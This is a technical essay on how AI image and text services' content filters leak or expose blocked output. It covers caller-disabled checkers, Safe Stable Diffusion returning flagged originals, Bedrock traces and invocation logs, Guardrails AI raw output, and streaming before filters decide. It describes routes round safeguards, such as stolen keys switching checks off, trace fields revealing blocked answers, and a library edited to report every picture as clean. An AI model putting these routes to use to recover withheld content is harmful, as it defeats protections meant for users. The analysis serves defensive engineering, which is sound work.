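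Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, updated in June 2026, advises customers whose requests are blocked to make their prompts more specific or adjust the tolerance. This is probably good advice for someone with a harmless prompt, since the company finds that vague prompts are more likely to be flagged. But the developer has to guess what went wrong, because they can't look at the flagged picture to see whether the detector made a mistake. A higher tolerance also applies to everything in the next request, including the kinds of content they would want blocked.

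The hosting company fal lets callers control the check in each request through the `enable_safety_checker` field. For its FLUX.2 service, the check is on by default, and the caller can turn it off. The response contains a list of images and puts the verdicts in a separate field, `has_nsfw_concepts`. The reference for the older FLUX.1 [dev] model describes the same arrangement, with the verdicts as a list of true-or-false values. Developers can use `has_nsfw_concepts` to monitor how often the detector flags pictures without storing any of them.

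Runware, which also offers access to many models, has two settings for FLUX.2 [pro]. One checks the generated content, which makes each request slower and slightly more expensive. The other checks the prompt and input images before generation and rejects flagged requests, so the caller isn't charged for an image. It does not check input videos, audio or documents.

The charge for checking output gives developers a small reason to leave the check off, and the saving grows with the number of pictures, enough that a developer who generates a million a month will notice it. Developers pay for the check and decide whether to use it, while the people who might come across a harmful picture have no say.

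| Service | What the caller can change | What the provider reports or returns |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Can disable the check through the API, but not for website use of the listed models | The published rule covers when the check runs |
| Black Forest Labs | Can adjust the tolerance | A status and an empty result |
| fal | Can turn the check off in a request | A list of images and a separate verdict field |
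| Runware | Can turn output checking on or off | Rejects flagged requests before generation if the caller has turned on that separate setting |

Even though these services offer closely related models, a developer can't assume that the rules for one Flux model apply to another, or that a model's rules stay the same when a different company hosts it. A request may also go through two checks in a row. If a company forwards requests to Black Forest Labs, for instance, turning off that company's check doesn't necessarily turn off the one at Black Forest Labs.

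### Who controls the step before delivery

When the check is a step in the caller's own program, the caller can leave it out, replace it or save the picture beforehand. A check on a server that the caller doesn't control can withhold the picture if it runs before anything recognisable leaves the server. A hosted service that sent live previews and checked only the final picture would have the same weakness as the drawing application.

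The provider also has to keep control of the settings. If callers can turn off a server-side check, a malicious caller gets much the same access as with a local check they can remove. But because the provider still runs the model, it can record who turned the check off, allow only approved customers to do so, or close an abusive account. The publisher of a local library can't do any of these things once someone has downloaded the code.

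A thief who steals a key with full access to fal's FLUX.2 service can send requests with the checker off, just as the legitimate customer can. With a stolen Black Forest Labs key, the thief can raise the tolerance to its maximum, but a picture flagged at that level still comes back as `null`. A provider that wants to let honest developers turn the checker off could reduce the risk by storing the setting in the customer's account and requiring a login separate from the key to change it.

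## The image pipeline that returns the pictures it blocked

Safe Stable Diffusion (`StableDiffusionPipelineSafe` in the Diffusers library) has a checker that blacks out flagged pictures, but the program returns the original in the same result. The developer doesn't have to leave out the checker or save an unfinished picture to get it.

The program has two safeguards. Guidance makes the model less likely to produce an unwanted picture, and the checker examines the pictures it does produce. Only the checker leaves flagged pictures recoverable, because it acts after the model has made them.

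### Steering pictures away from a written list

The guidance method comes from a 2023 paper by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, *Safe Latent Diffusion*. At each step, an ordinary Stable Diffusion program estimates the noise in the latent twice, once with the prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, based on a written list of unwanted things such as hate, nudity, blood, drug use and weapons. Some refinements aside, the program uses this combined estimate:

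*u* + *g*(*p* − *u* − *γ*)

Here *u* is the estimate without the prompt, *p* is the estimate with it, and *g* sets how closely the picture follows the prompt (7.5 by default). The correction *γ* is a fraction of *s* − *u*, where *s* is the estimate for the unwanted list, so subtracting *γ* pushes the picture away from the list. The program calculates the fraction separately for each number in the latent. A threshold sets the fraction to zero in many places, which keeps changes to the picture small. By default, the program waits ten steps before it starts correcting, so the overall composition can form first.

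Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on the same 4,703 prompts that had led Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce inappropriate pictures 39% of the time, and generated ten pictures from each. At the strongest of four guidance settings, two automatic classifiers flagged only 9% of the pictures as inappropriate, a fall of more than 75%. The true figure was probably lower, because the researchers estimated that the classifiers' false-alarm rate was also about 9%.

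The medium setting, the default in Diffusers, gave 19%. That is no better than the 18% from putting the unwanted list into Stable Diffusion's ordinary "negative prompt", although the negative prompt changed the pictures more. These results are also for an old model. More recently, *T2ISafety* (Li, 2025) reported that 15 image models still tended to produce toxic content, even with defences such as concept erasing, which alters a model to stop it producing a particular thing.

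Guidance therefore misses some pictures that a checker could catch. Schramowski and colleagues recommended using Stable Diffusion's checker alongside guidance in sensitive applications, such as those involving children.

### How the checking function works

Once the decoder has produced the finished pictures, the program passes the whole batch to a function named `run_safety_checker`. In MindSpore's version of the code, the function works like this:

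1. It copies the batch. The program will return the first set of pictures for display, and the copy preserves the originals.
2. It runs the detector, which compares each picture with the stored concepts and returns a list of verdicts, one for each picture.
3. It creates a second array, `flagged_images`, with room for exactly two pictures. Both start out black.
4. If any verdict is "yes", it writes a warning to the developer's log.
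5. It goes through the verdicts in order. For each "yes", it puts the original picture into the same position in `flagged_images`, then blacks out the picture in the display set.
6. It returns the display set, the verdicts and `flagged_images`.

The program then puts `flagged_images` into the result under the name `unsafe_images`. If the developer has removed the checker, the function skips these steps, and both the verdicts and the flagged pictures are empty.

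The detector in this pipeline leaves the pictures unchanged, so the function doesn't need the copy it makes in the first step. The copy matters if a developer substitutes the standard Stable Diffusion checker, which blacks out flagged pictures itself. The function saves the originals before that checker runs, so it still returns the pictures that were blocked.

The log contains a warning that the checker has detected possible "NSFW" (not safe for work) content and that the program will return a black image instead. If guidance is on, the warning ends with "You may look at this images in the `unsafe_images` variable", followed by "at your own discretion". If guidance is off, it ends with "Try again with a different prompt and/or seed", where the seed is the number that determines the random starting noise.

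The second ending omits `unsafe_images`, but the function fills that array the same way whether guidance is on or off. A developer who has turned guidance off, perhaps to compare pictures with and without it, could reasonably conclude from the log that the original is gone.

The programmers may have thought that guidance would make a picture milder, and so more suitable for a developer to look at. That would explain the two endings, but it would also be a reason to withhold the originals when guidance is off. The pipeline instead returns those originals, which are likely to be more explicit, without telling the developer.

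When guidance is off, the program also displays the warning "Safety checker disabled!", although the checker is still running. A developer who believes this warning has even less reason to expect a field containing blocked pictures.

### Two faults in the code

The function also has two programming errors that affect the information the caller gets about a blocked picture. *diffusers 源码解析(五十)* ("Diffusers source code analysis, part 50"), a copy of Hugging Face's 2024 Diffusers code with Chinese comments, has the same errors, so MindSpore's programmers evidently carried them over from Diffusers.

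The first error is in the loop that goes through the verdicts. The list of verdicts has the name `has_nsfw_concept`, and the loop uses the same name for the single verdict it is currently examining:

`for idx, has_nsfw_concept in enumerate(has_nsfw_concept)`

Python still goes through the original list, so the function blacks out the right pictures. But each pass through the loop assigns a single verdict to that name, so the function returns only the last verdict instead of the list.

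Suppose a developer requests two pictures, and the detector's verdict is "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. On the first pass, the function saves the original picture and blacks out the display copy. On the second pass, it does nothing because the verdict is "no". The caller receives one black picture, one harmless picture, the blocked original and a verdict of "no".

This would happen often. If the checker flags one picture in ten, independently of the others, it will flag at least one picture in 19% of two-picture batches. In 9% of batches, it will flag the first and pass the second, so nearly half of the batches with a blocked picture would come with a verdict of "no".

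The loop runs only if the detector has flagged something, so a batch with no flagged pictures still comes with a proper list. A developer who tests an application only on harmless prompts will see correct lists every time. If the application searches the list for a "yes", it will crash the first time the checker blocks anything, because the value is no longer a list.

A simpler test, `if result.nsfw_content_detected`, fails in a different way. Python treats any non-empty list as true, even if every item in it is false, so an application using this test will treat every batch the filter checks as flagged, including clean ones.

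The second error is the fixed size of `flagged_images`. Suppose the developer requests four pictures, and the verdicts are "no", "yes", "no" and "yes". The function stores the second picture in the second position. It then tries to store the fourth picture in a fourth position, which doesn't exist, and the program stops with an error. The caller gets no pictures, not even the two harmless ones. By this point the log already contains the warning, including the offer to look at the flagged pictures.

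The same failure occurs whenever the checker flags a picture in the third position or later. With one picture in ten flagged, as before, 19% of four-picture batches would fail. This error doesn't expose anything through the result, but a developer whose checking function crashes often may well remove the checker, which would expose everything.

| Detector's verdicts | Verdict field in the result | `unsafe_images` |
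|---|---|---|
| No, no | A list: no, no | Two black pictures |
| Yes | A single "yes" | The blocked picture and a black one |
| Yes, no | A single "no" | The blocked picture and a black one |
| No, yes | A single "yes" | A black picture and the blocked one |
| No, yes, no, yes | None, because the program stops | None |

Neither error is likely to be fixed. Hugging Face has marked the pipeline as deprecated and won't accept any changes to it, including corrections. It advises anyone who has trouble with the pipeline to reinstall the last version of Diffusers that supported it. MindSpore's version would need a separate correction.

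### What the documentation leaves out

A developer could still avoid trouble by reading the reference page carefully, but its explanations of the result's fields list `images` twice. The first entry describes the pictures for display. The second describes pictures that the checker flagged, and should be named `unsafe_images`. The correct name appears in the technical summary of the class just above, so an attentive reader can work out what happened, but someone who searches the explanations for `unsafe_images` will find nothing.

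The mistake is old. Hugging Face's documentation for Diffusers 0.8.0, an early version that included this pipeline, has the same wrong name.

That entry is also wrong about the field's contents. According to the documentation, the field is empty (`None`) if the checker flagged nothing. In the code, it is empty only if there was no check, and a clean batch comes with two black pictures. As a result, an application that treats anything in the field as a sign of trouble will raise an alarm for every batch, and one that counts the pictures will always count two.

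The page's description of the full result is also incomplete. It mentions only the pictures and a list of verdicts, which is what the ordinary Stable Diffusion pipeline returns. The safe version also returns the flagged pictures and the text of the active safety concept.

There is a good reason to include the concept. Schramowski and colleagues worried that people could use similar methods for censorship, and urged anyone using their method to state openly what it suppressed. The paper doesn't make a comparable argument for returning the flagged pictures.

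Developers can also ask for the result as a plain sequence of values instead of an object with named fields. In MindSpore's version, the flagged pictures come last in that sequence, after the safety concept, but in the object they come before it. A developer who expects two values and unpacks exactly two will get an error, which at least shows that the documentation is missing something. If the developer instead keeps the whole sequence and reads only the first two values, the code runs without an error.

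### How blocked pictures reach users by accident

An application might make two pictures for each request. The developer writes a helper that saves every picture in the result to the user's folder, and a gallery page shows everything in the folder so users can come back to their pictures later. This ordinary code would be safe with the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline.

Now the developer switches to `StableDiffusionPipelineSafe`, perhaps because its name sounds safer. A user makes a request, and the checker flags the first picture. The main page correctly shows a black square and a harmless picture. But the helper saves all four pictures in the result: the black square, the harmless picture, the blocked original and a spare black picture. The user can then see the blocked picture in the gallery.

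The developer might notice during testing that even a harmless request for two pictures puts four files in the folder, two of them black. The obvious fix, deleting files that are completely black, tidies the gallery in every test with a harmless prompt but doesn't delete blocked pictures.

A rule based on the verdict would not reliably help either. If the application deleted saved results whose verdict is "yes", it would still keep this one, because the detector flagged the first picture but passed the second, so the stored verdict is "no".

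Similar accidents can happen without a gallery. A developer might cache whole results to avoid making the same picture twice, or attach them to error reports. The blocked picture is then stored or sent with them, and more people can open it than the developer intended. This can happen with the filter on and without anyone bypassing it.

An application can prevent this accident by taking the display pictures out of the result immediately and discarding the rest. Hugging Face's own example does this by keeping only `.images[0]`. A developer who copies the example is safe as long as they don't later save more of the result.

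### What the extra field is worth

In the standard pipeline, `run_safety_checker` returns only the pictures and the verdicts, as the code in *diffusers 源码解析(五十)* shows. The checker blacks out the flagged pictures before the function returns them. The list of verdicts is returned unchanged, so a "yes, no" batch keeps both verdicts. If the gallery's developer had stayed with the standard pipeline, the same helper would have saved a black square and a harmless picture.

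The drawback is that the developer can't see what the checker objected to. Packt's *Turning off the model safety checker*, a passage from a programming guide, notes that false alarms can produce completely black images and suggests turning the checker off temporarily during testing. That is a sensible way to look at a few pictures, but the developer has to remember to turn the checker back on before the public uses the application.

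According to *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, the learner with the toy cat went further and edited the library itself so that it skipped the check and reported `False` for every picture. Any application using the edited code on that computer would have recorded unchecked pictures as clean.

Researchers also benefit from seeing the originals. Someone who studies guidance needs to know what is still wrong with the flagged pictures and whether the checker was right to flag them. The extra field returns those pictures in the same run, while the display copies stay black.

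The gain is fairly small, though. A researcher with a local copy can run the model without the checker and apply a detector separately, which gives them every picture with a correct verdict. They may prefer this anyway, since the field is unreliable for batches of more than two pictures. Large batches are common in research, and a study of false alarms would trigger the error repeatedly.

A careless developer could lose more, because they may show a stranger a picture that the checker was meant to hide and not find out until someone complains. How often this has happened is unknown. The program came out of a research project and is now deprecated, so probably few public applications still use it, and most of its remaining users may want to see the originals.

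Even so, returning the originals seems a poor default. A researcher who wants flagged pictures could request them with an extra setting, while the developer who would mishandle them doesn't know they are there. The log message doesn't solve this, because it appears only after the checker has flagged something, and with guidance off it doesn't mention the originals at all.

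## Blocked text in traces, raw-output fields and logs

Safe Stable Diffusion returns a blocked picture in a field beside its replacement. Text services rarely do this with blocked answers, but many produce a diagnostic record of what the filter did, and that record can include the blocked answer.

Developers need a record of why a filter blocked a response. If a bank's chatbot starts refusing to discuss mortgages, the developer can't tell from the stock message alone whether the cause is the bank's list of forbidden topics, a violence detector or a rule about account numbers. Quoting the text that triggered the filter is the quickest way to show the developer the cause.

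### Block, mask and detect on Amazon Bedrock

Developers can set a Bedrock guardrail to block, mask or only detect content, and they can choose different actions for requests and answers. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types of personally identifiable information (PII), including names, passwords and card numbers. Developers can set a separate action for each type and add their own patterns, such as one for booking numbers.

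Blocking can withhold an otherwise useful reply from a customer because of one stray phone number, whereas masking removes only the number. The status field is `guardrail_intervened` in both cases. AWS advises developers to distinguish them by turning on the trace and reading the `action` in each entry, which is `BLOCKED` or `ANONYMIZED`. AWS says tracing is the only way to detect masking. An application could probably recognise a block without the trace by comparing the answer with its own stock message, but that wouldn't reveal the cause.

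Detect mode withholds nothing, so the finding appears only in the trace. たかくに (2025) tried the mode when AWS launched it in April 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*). The trace recorded an insult in the request, with high confidence and the action `NONE`, and the model still replied with a list of songs.

The status in that test was `end_turn`, which marks a normal finish. The AWS sample program that たかくに adapted prints the trace only when the status is `guardrail_intervened`, so it would not have shown the detection. たかくに's version prints every response in full, which is convenient for testing, but if the developer later switches to masking, the same line of code will print the text that the mask removes.

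### What the trace contains

Bedrock returns a trace only if the developer enables it in the request. The trace mainly contains text from the model, in a field named `modelOutput`, and each filter's findings, called assessments.

AWS's *Test your guardrail* defines `modelOutput` as "containing the outputs from the model that was blocked". That definition is for Bedrock's InvokeModel interface, but the Converse interface's trace has the same field, and AWS says it holds the answer before masking. If the guardrail blocks the request, the model never runs, so there is no answer to record. たかくに's trace, from a test in which the guardrail took no action, has no `modelOutput` field either. The field therefore seems to appear when the guardrail has withheld something from an answer, which is when its contents are most sensitive.

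The assessments quote less, and how much they quote depends on the filter:

| Filter | What its entry in the trace contains |
|---|---|
| Forbidden topic | The developer's name for the topic, and the action |
| Harmful content | The category, the detector's confidence, and the action |
| Word list | The matching word or phrase, and the action |
| Personal details | The type of detail, the matching text, and the action |
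| Developer's own pattern | The pattern and its name, the matching text, and the action |

When a personal detail is masked, the record includes the original in a field named `match`. AWS says this is intentional, so that applications can use the original in their own logic. For example, an application might check whether a masked email address is the company's own public one and restore it. The entries for topics and harmful content don't quote the text, but a caller who has the trace can read the whole answer in `modelOutput`.

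Any caller who can turn on the trace can therefore recover a blocked answer. Because the trace is set in each request, someone with a stolen key can turn it on as easily as the developer can.

To guard against carelessness, AWS tells developers to treat the trace as sensitive data and not to log it with ordinary responses. The sample program on the same page, however, prints the whole trace whenever the guardrail acts. This does little harm on a programmer's own screen. But many hosting services store whatever a program prints, so a developer who deploys the sample as written may create the kind of log that AWS warns against.

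### The invocation log

Bedrock can also write a model invocation log, which is off by default. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, the log collects full requests and responses from the developer's whole account in one AWS geographical region. A developer who turns it on to investigate one application will therefore also record any others in that account and region. Bedrock sends the log to the developer's own storage, which can be an Amazon S3 bucket (a file store), a log group in Amazon's CloudWatch service, or both.

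AWS's notice that blocked content appears in the log as plain text applies to every type of guardrail filter, and its only condition is that the log is on. Leaving the trace off may therefore not keep blocked answers out of the log. AWS also says the log's `input` field always contains the original request, regardless of masking or any other guardrail action.

Anyone with access to the bucket or log group in the developer's account can read all this. That might be two programmers at a small firm, or an entire operations team with no connection to the chatbot at a large one. Developers can also search the logs with AWS's query tools or stream them as they arrive to other services, where other people can read them.

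AWS gives developers two ways to avoid storing blocked content in plain text. They can turn the log off, but they then lose a record they may need when a customer complains. They can also use CloudWatch's log data protection, which masks sensitive values. This works well for card numbers, which have a recognisable form, but less well for a blocked paragraph of violent text, because masking a few short values would not make it harmless.

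Prowler, a company that makes tools for checking cloud security, recommends encrypting the logs, limiting who can read them and scanning the S3 copies for personal data with Amazon's Macie service. Encryption protects against someone who gets the stored files without the key, but not against a colleague who has permission to read the logs but doesn't need to.

### One card number in seven places

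An online shop runs a support bot on Bedrock. The developer masks card numbers in answers and has turned on both the trace and the invocation log. AWS says the detector recognises card numbers even when only the last four digits are present, so it may mask a harmless phrase such as "the card ending in 1111". The developer uses the trace to check how often that happens.

1. A customer asks which card the shop has on file. A year ago, a member of staff typed the full number into a free-text note, and the application includes recent notes in its request to the model.
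2. The model answers, "We have card 4111 1111 1111 1111 on file." (This is a standard test number.)
3. The guardrail masks the number, and the customer sees "We have card {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER} on file."
4. The response that reaches the application also contains the trace, with the number in `modelOutput` and again in `match`.
5. The programmer believed that `guardrail_intervened` always meant a block, and wrote a rule that reports it as an error. The application sends the whole response to an outside error-tracking service.
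6. Bedrock writes the request, including the note, and the response, including the trace, to the invocation log.

| Place | Copies of the number | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Trace in the response | 2 | The application, and any programmer who inspects the response |
| Error report | 2 | Staff with access to the error-tracking service, and the company that runs it |
| Invocation log | 3 | Anyone with access to the log group, and users of any service it feeds |

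That makes seven copies besides the original note, and the customer sees none of them. If the customer asks four more questions and the application includes the note each time, the log will gain at least four more copies.

Prowler publishes a very similar sample, in which the main answer shows a placeholder instead of a card number but the logged record contains the number in both `modelOutput` and `match`. Prowler has a commercial interest in such findings, but AWS's documentation describes the two fields in the same way.

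The shop could remove some of the copies without losing much. The application could take the type and the action from the trace, then discard the rest before any other code handles the response. The error report would then contain no card number, and the first two copies would last only a moment, but the three copies in the log would remain.

If the guardrail also masked card numbers in requests, the model wouldn't receive this one and it wouldn't appear in `modelOutput`, but the log would still contain the original request. The guardrail doesn't check tool arguments, so it wouldn't mask a number that the model passes to a tool that writes files, for example.

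### Raw and validated output in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI is an open-source Python library that developers wrap around their calls to a model. Its ordinary result has fields for both versions of the answer, so developers don't need to turn on a trace. Guardrails AI's *Guards* lists these fields as `raw_llm_output`, for the model's unchanged text, and `validated_output`, for the text after checking and any correction.

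Guardrails AI's *Check whether an LLM response contains PII (Personally Identifiable Information)* shows the complete result of checking a text that contains an email address and a phone number, with the library set to correct whatever it finds. Both appear as placeholders in `validated_output` and in full in `raw_llm_output`. The result also has `validation_passed=True`, because the corrected text is acceptable. A developer who stores only results that passed, assuming they are clean, will still store the address and the number.

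Developers have to opt in to correction. By default, a failed check raises an exception, an error that stops the program unless the developer's code handles it. Before version 0.6, the library did nothing by default, so the text went through unless the developer looked at the check's result. According to Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.6.0*, new users found it hard to tell whether their checks were working. The new default is safer for end users because they don't see flagged text merely because a developer forgot to look at the result.

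The exception raised when a filter blocks text can contain that text. In Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, the personal-data detector rejects a sentence that contains a name and an email address, and the error message includes the full sentence. Programs commonly log their errors, so the setting that hides the sentence from the user can also put it in a log. Guardrails AI's *LLM Error Handling and Retries* recommends exceptions for complicated applications, which often have more logs and more people reading them.

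Whoever writes a detector decides whether its error message quotes the flagged text. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* includes code for a simple rude-word detector that deletes the words before composing its message. The explanation below the code shows the message with the rude word still in it, so the library's documentation is unreliable about what a developer will find in the log.

The same page lists a stricter action, `refrain`, which returns an empty value instead of output that is not safe to return. But the library also keeps a history of each call, and Guardrails AI describes one field of that history as the exact outputs of every call to the model. If the developer has set the library to ask the model for a better answer, the history also contains the rejected drafts. As with any local library, the main danger is that a careless developer writes the history or the raw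 field to disk.

### Labels without blocking on Azure OpenAI

By default, Azure OpenAI reports filter results as labels, with almost no quoted text. For each of four harm categories, the developer gets a severity level and is told whether the service filtered the text. The default setting blocks medium and high severity in both requests and answers. A developer can log these labels without storing any text from a blocked answer, though the severity level reveals something about it. The labels for copied code also include a link to a public source of the code and its licence.

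Microsoft also has a setting called "Annotate only", under which the service labels an answer but still delivers all of it in the main field. There is therefore no withheld text for a second channel to expose. Microsoft publishes an example response in which the detector has found code from a public repository and the answer appears in full.

Who may use the setting depends on the detector. Microsoft lets any customer choose it for optional detectors, such as those for copyrighted text and code, according to *Configure content filters*. Customers need Microsoft's approval to use it for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft says nobody can currently become one. The detector for personal data is a preview feature, and developers have to turn it on.

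AWS is much less restrictive than Microsoft. たかくに reports that detect mode is available for every filter in a Bedrock guardrail. Microsoft's rule prevents honest developers from observing the harm detectors on real traffic without also blocking some of it, but it also prevents a thief with an ordinary customer's key from using "Annotate only" to get the worst answers that Azure would have blocked.

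The rule doesn't cover the optional detectors. A request to Azure can name a configuration other than the one the developer assigned to the model, and Azure uses the named one for that request. If a test configuration that only labels copied text is left in place, any program with the key can therefore use it until the developer deletes it.

### Findings in an error message

Some companies put a gateway between their applications and the providers' models so that one team can manage keys, costs and filters. LiteLLM, one such gateway, can send text to a Bedrock guardrail for checking. According to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, when the guardrail blocks text, the application by default receives an error identifying the filter that acted and the forbidden topic, along with the stock message. An application that called Bedrock's Converse interface directly would have to turn on the trace to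 get the filter and topic.

It is less clear whether the error can quote a personal detail. LiteLLM's example request contains an email address, but the error printed beneath it reports a forbidden topic named "Coffee", so the example doesn't show whether an error would include the address. The Bedrock function that LiteLLM calls does return such details. A sample response on C# Corner, a website for programmers, has placeholders in the text but includes the original values, "Joe" and "United Kingdom", in the `match` fields. In that sample the filter masked the details and didn't block the text, and LiteLLM doesn't document whether it removes these values before it builds the error. Developers who use the gateway should test it with invented details before letting an application store or display its errors.

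A finding in an error message also tends to reach more people than one in a trace. Developers have to request a trace and write code to read it, whereas many applications log errors automatically and a few show them to end users. LiteLLM also writes the findings to the gateway's spend log, which records the cost of each request, so the people who manage the budget may be able to read them.

Developers can turn the error off with a setting named `disable_exception_on_block`, which is meant for chat programs that handle errors badly. The application then gets an ordinary successful response containing the stock message. In LiteLLM's example, the finish reason is `stop`, the same as for a complete answer, so the application can't tell from that field that the guardrail acted. LiteLLM avoids both problems in another mode, in which the developer lists the checks in the gateway's own settings and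 the error contains only the check's name, the category and a score.

Other gateways return less by default. WSO2's gateway includes category scores in its error only if the developer turns on "Show Assessment". When a Bedrock guardrail blocks something, agentgateway returns an error status and the stock message. The application's developer can tell from this that the guardrail acted, but has to ask whoever runs the gateway which rule was responsible.

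## Text delivered before the filter has decided

Streaming can expose part of an answer before the filter decides whether to block it, while traces and logs can expose a blocked answer afterward. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a streaming service sends them to the user as the model produces them, which is why chatbots seem to type. A detector often needs more than the first few words to judge where an answer is going, and by the time it has enough text, the user may have read those words.

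Companies stream answers because people dislike waiting. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, part of the chip company's documentation for its filtering software, reports a test of 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and after 3.68 seconds without it. The longest wait without streaming was 7.42 seconds. The streamed test used a setting named `stream_first`, which sends text before checking it, so some of the time saved probably came from not waiting for the filter.

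### How much text can get out

Suppose a service sends every token immediately, while a detector checks the answer so far at regular intervals. In the worst case, a forbidden passage begins just after a check. The detector doesn't look again until the next check, then needs some time to reach a verdict, and the model keeps producing text throughout. If *r* is the output speed in tokens per second, *I* the interval between checks and *d* the detector's delay, then:

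exposed text ≤ *r* × (*I* + *d*)

At 80 tokens a second, with a 2-second interval and a 0.5-second delay, the limit is 80 × 2.5 = 200 tokens. That is about 150 English words, or a long paragraph.

| Output speed (tokens per second) | Checking interval | Detector's delay | Most text exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 s | 0.5 s | 200 tokens |
| 80 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 80 tokens |
| 80 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 168 tokens |
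| 240 | 2 s | 0.5 s | 600 tokens |

Checking more often reduces the exposure, but at 80 tokens a second with a half-second delay, even constant checking would leave up to 40 tokens exposed. Switching to a model three times as fast would triple the exposure unless the checks speed up too.

The limit counts only text from the start of the forbidden passage, and it assumes that the detector flags the passage at the next check. If the detector needs one more check, another 160 tokens are delivered in the first example. If it never flags the passage, the whole answer is delivered.

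A service can avoid this exposure with a buffer, which holds back each piece of text until the detector has passed it. The user then waits up to *I* + *d*, or 2.5 seconds in the first example, before seeing anything, and the text arrives in bursts. A buffer can't take back pieces that have already passed, so if a later sentence shows that the opening paragraph was part of something harmful, the user already has that paragraph.

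### Refusals that arrive partway through an answer

Anthropic's safety classifiers can stop a Claude model before it produces any output or partway through an answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, as it stood in November 2026, tells developers to treat any partial output as incomplete and discard it. Once Anthropic has sent text to a developer's program, only that program can delete it.

The notice comes in an event after the text, with the stop reason `refusal`. By then the text may be on the user's screen, and it is also in the conversation history that the application sends with each new request. Anthropic says developers must remove or reword the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history, because the model will otherwise keep refusing. The sample code clears the history but leaves the developer to remove any text on the screen. If an application ignores the stop reason,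 the partial text will stay on display, and the user may think the connection failed.

The refusal can't arrive as an ordinary web error because a server sends its success or error code before the text. Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* describes the same restriction in a gateway between AI agents and models. The gateway normally returns an error when a filter acts on an agent's request, so the agent's software records the step as failed. Once a stream has begun, the gateway can only put the blocking message into the stream, and the agent receives it as part of the reply.

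Developers can also ask Anthropic to pass a refused request to another Claude model. If the refusal comes partway through a stream, the second model continues from the text already sent, and Anthropic tells developers that "nothing you have already received is invalidated". In a non-streaming request, Anthropic leaves the partial text out of the response, and the second model answers without seeing it.

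When a response is streamed, the caller has already received the partial text by the time the classifier acts. For a non-streaming request, Anthropic buffers the whole answer on its own servers until it is complete, so it can discard the partial text.

The instructions for streams seem a little inconsistent. Without a second model, the developer should discard the partial text, but with one, that text becomes the opening of the final answer. One possible reason is that Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a refusal by one model doesn't necessarily mean that the text so far is unacceptable from another. To keep users from ever seeing text from a refused attempt, a developer can use non-streaming requests or hold the stream on their own server until the stop reason arrives.

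### Azure and Bedrock let developers choose

Microsoft and AWS both buffer streamed text by default and offer a faster mode that doesn't. Microsoft calls its faster mode the Asynchronous Filter, because the filter runs alongside the stream instead of holding it up. Microsoft's *Content streaming* and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describe the choices:

| Mode | What the service holds back | For how long | Who has to remove text flagged late |
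|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | Each chunk of the answer | Until the filter has passed it | Nobody, because the service doesn't send a flagged chunk |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | Nothing until the filter finds a violation, then the rest | No wait; the warning comes within about 1,000 characters of the violation | The developer's application |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | One or more chunks | Until the scan is complete | Nobody, because the service doesn't send a flagged chunk |
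| Bedrock, asynchronous | Nothing until the scan finds a violation, then later chunks | No wait, and AWS gives no limit for the warning | The developer's application |

A thousand characters is about 250 tokens, or roughly three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second. Many chatbot answers are shorter than that, so a user could receive an entire forbidden answer before the warning.

Microsoft publishes a sample in which someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The service sends the answer token by token, then reports that it has detected protected text and ends the stream. The report covers characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt, so the service had already sent up to 991 of those characters. The report also contains `filtered: true`. In this mode, that value means the service stopped the stream, so developers can't take it as proof that nobody received the lyrics.

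In another of Microsoft's samples, the model answers a harmless question about colour, and the message marking a normal finish arrives before the filter's last report. An application that stops reading at the finish message would miss that report. If the filter had flagged the last few sentences, the application would leave them on the screen.

Each report from Azure's asynchronous filter includes a number, `check_offset`, that marks how far the filter has fully checked the text. A careful developer could display only the text before that point and keep the rest on the application's server until the filter has checked it. This protects the end user about as well as the default mode does, but the caller still receives the unchecked text, so a malicious caller still gains from the faster mode.

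Microsoft recommends the default mode for applications that can't withdraw text once users have seen it, such as customer chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the faster mode for internal programming tools and creative-writing assistants whose developers can remove flagged text themselves. The faster mode also carries some legal risk for developers. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over a model's output, but text that the filter flags late may not be covered.

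On Bedrock, the faster mode doesn't support masking. A service can't replace a card number with a tag once it has sent the number, so the online shop in the earlier example would have to use synchronous mode to mask numbers in a stream.

The two companies also put the setting in different places. On Bedrock, the caller selects asynchronous mode in the request, so anyone with a stolen key can select it. On Azure, someone with permission to change the account's filters has to create a configuration that uses asynchronous mode. As with "Annotate only", though, any program with the key can use a configuration left over from testing.

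Turning streaming off avoids most of these problems. When Azure's filter flags a non-streaming answer, the service normally returns no text, though Microsoft says that in rare cases it can return part of a longer answer.

### Answers that disappear from the screen

Some chat products have shown users an answer and then taken it away. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (January 2025) described asking the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot about Tiananmen Square. The chatbot began to write about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and displayed a stock sentence suggesting another subject. It did the same with several paragraphs about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

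Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, timed the chatbot's deletions for the German broadcaster DW. In English, the chatbot wrote a 677-word answer about the camps in Xinjiang and deleted it two seconds later. It also finished its answers about Tibet and about whether Taiwan is a sovereign state before deleting them, so the user received the whole text in all three cases. On Tiananmen, the chatbot stopped soon after it began.

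Meyer also ran a small version of the model on a laptop, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The small version is a different model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a separate check in the hosted service caused at least some of the deletions.

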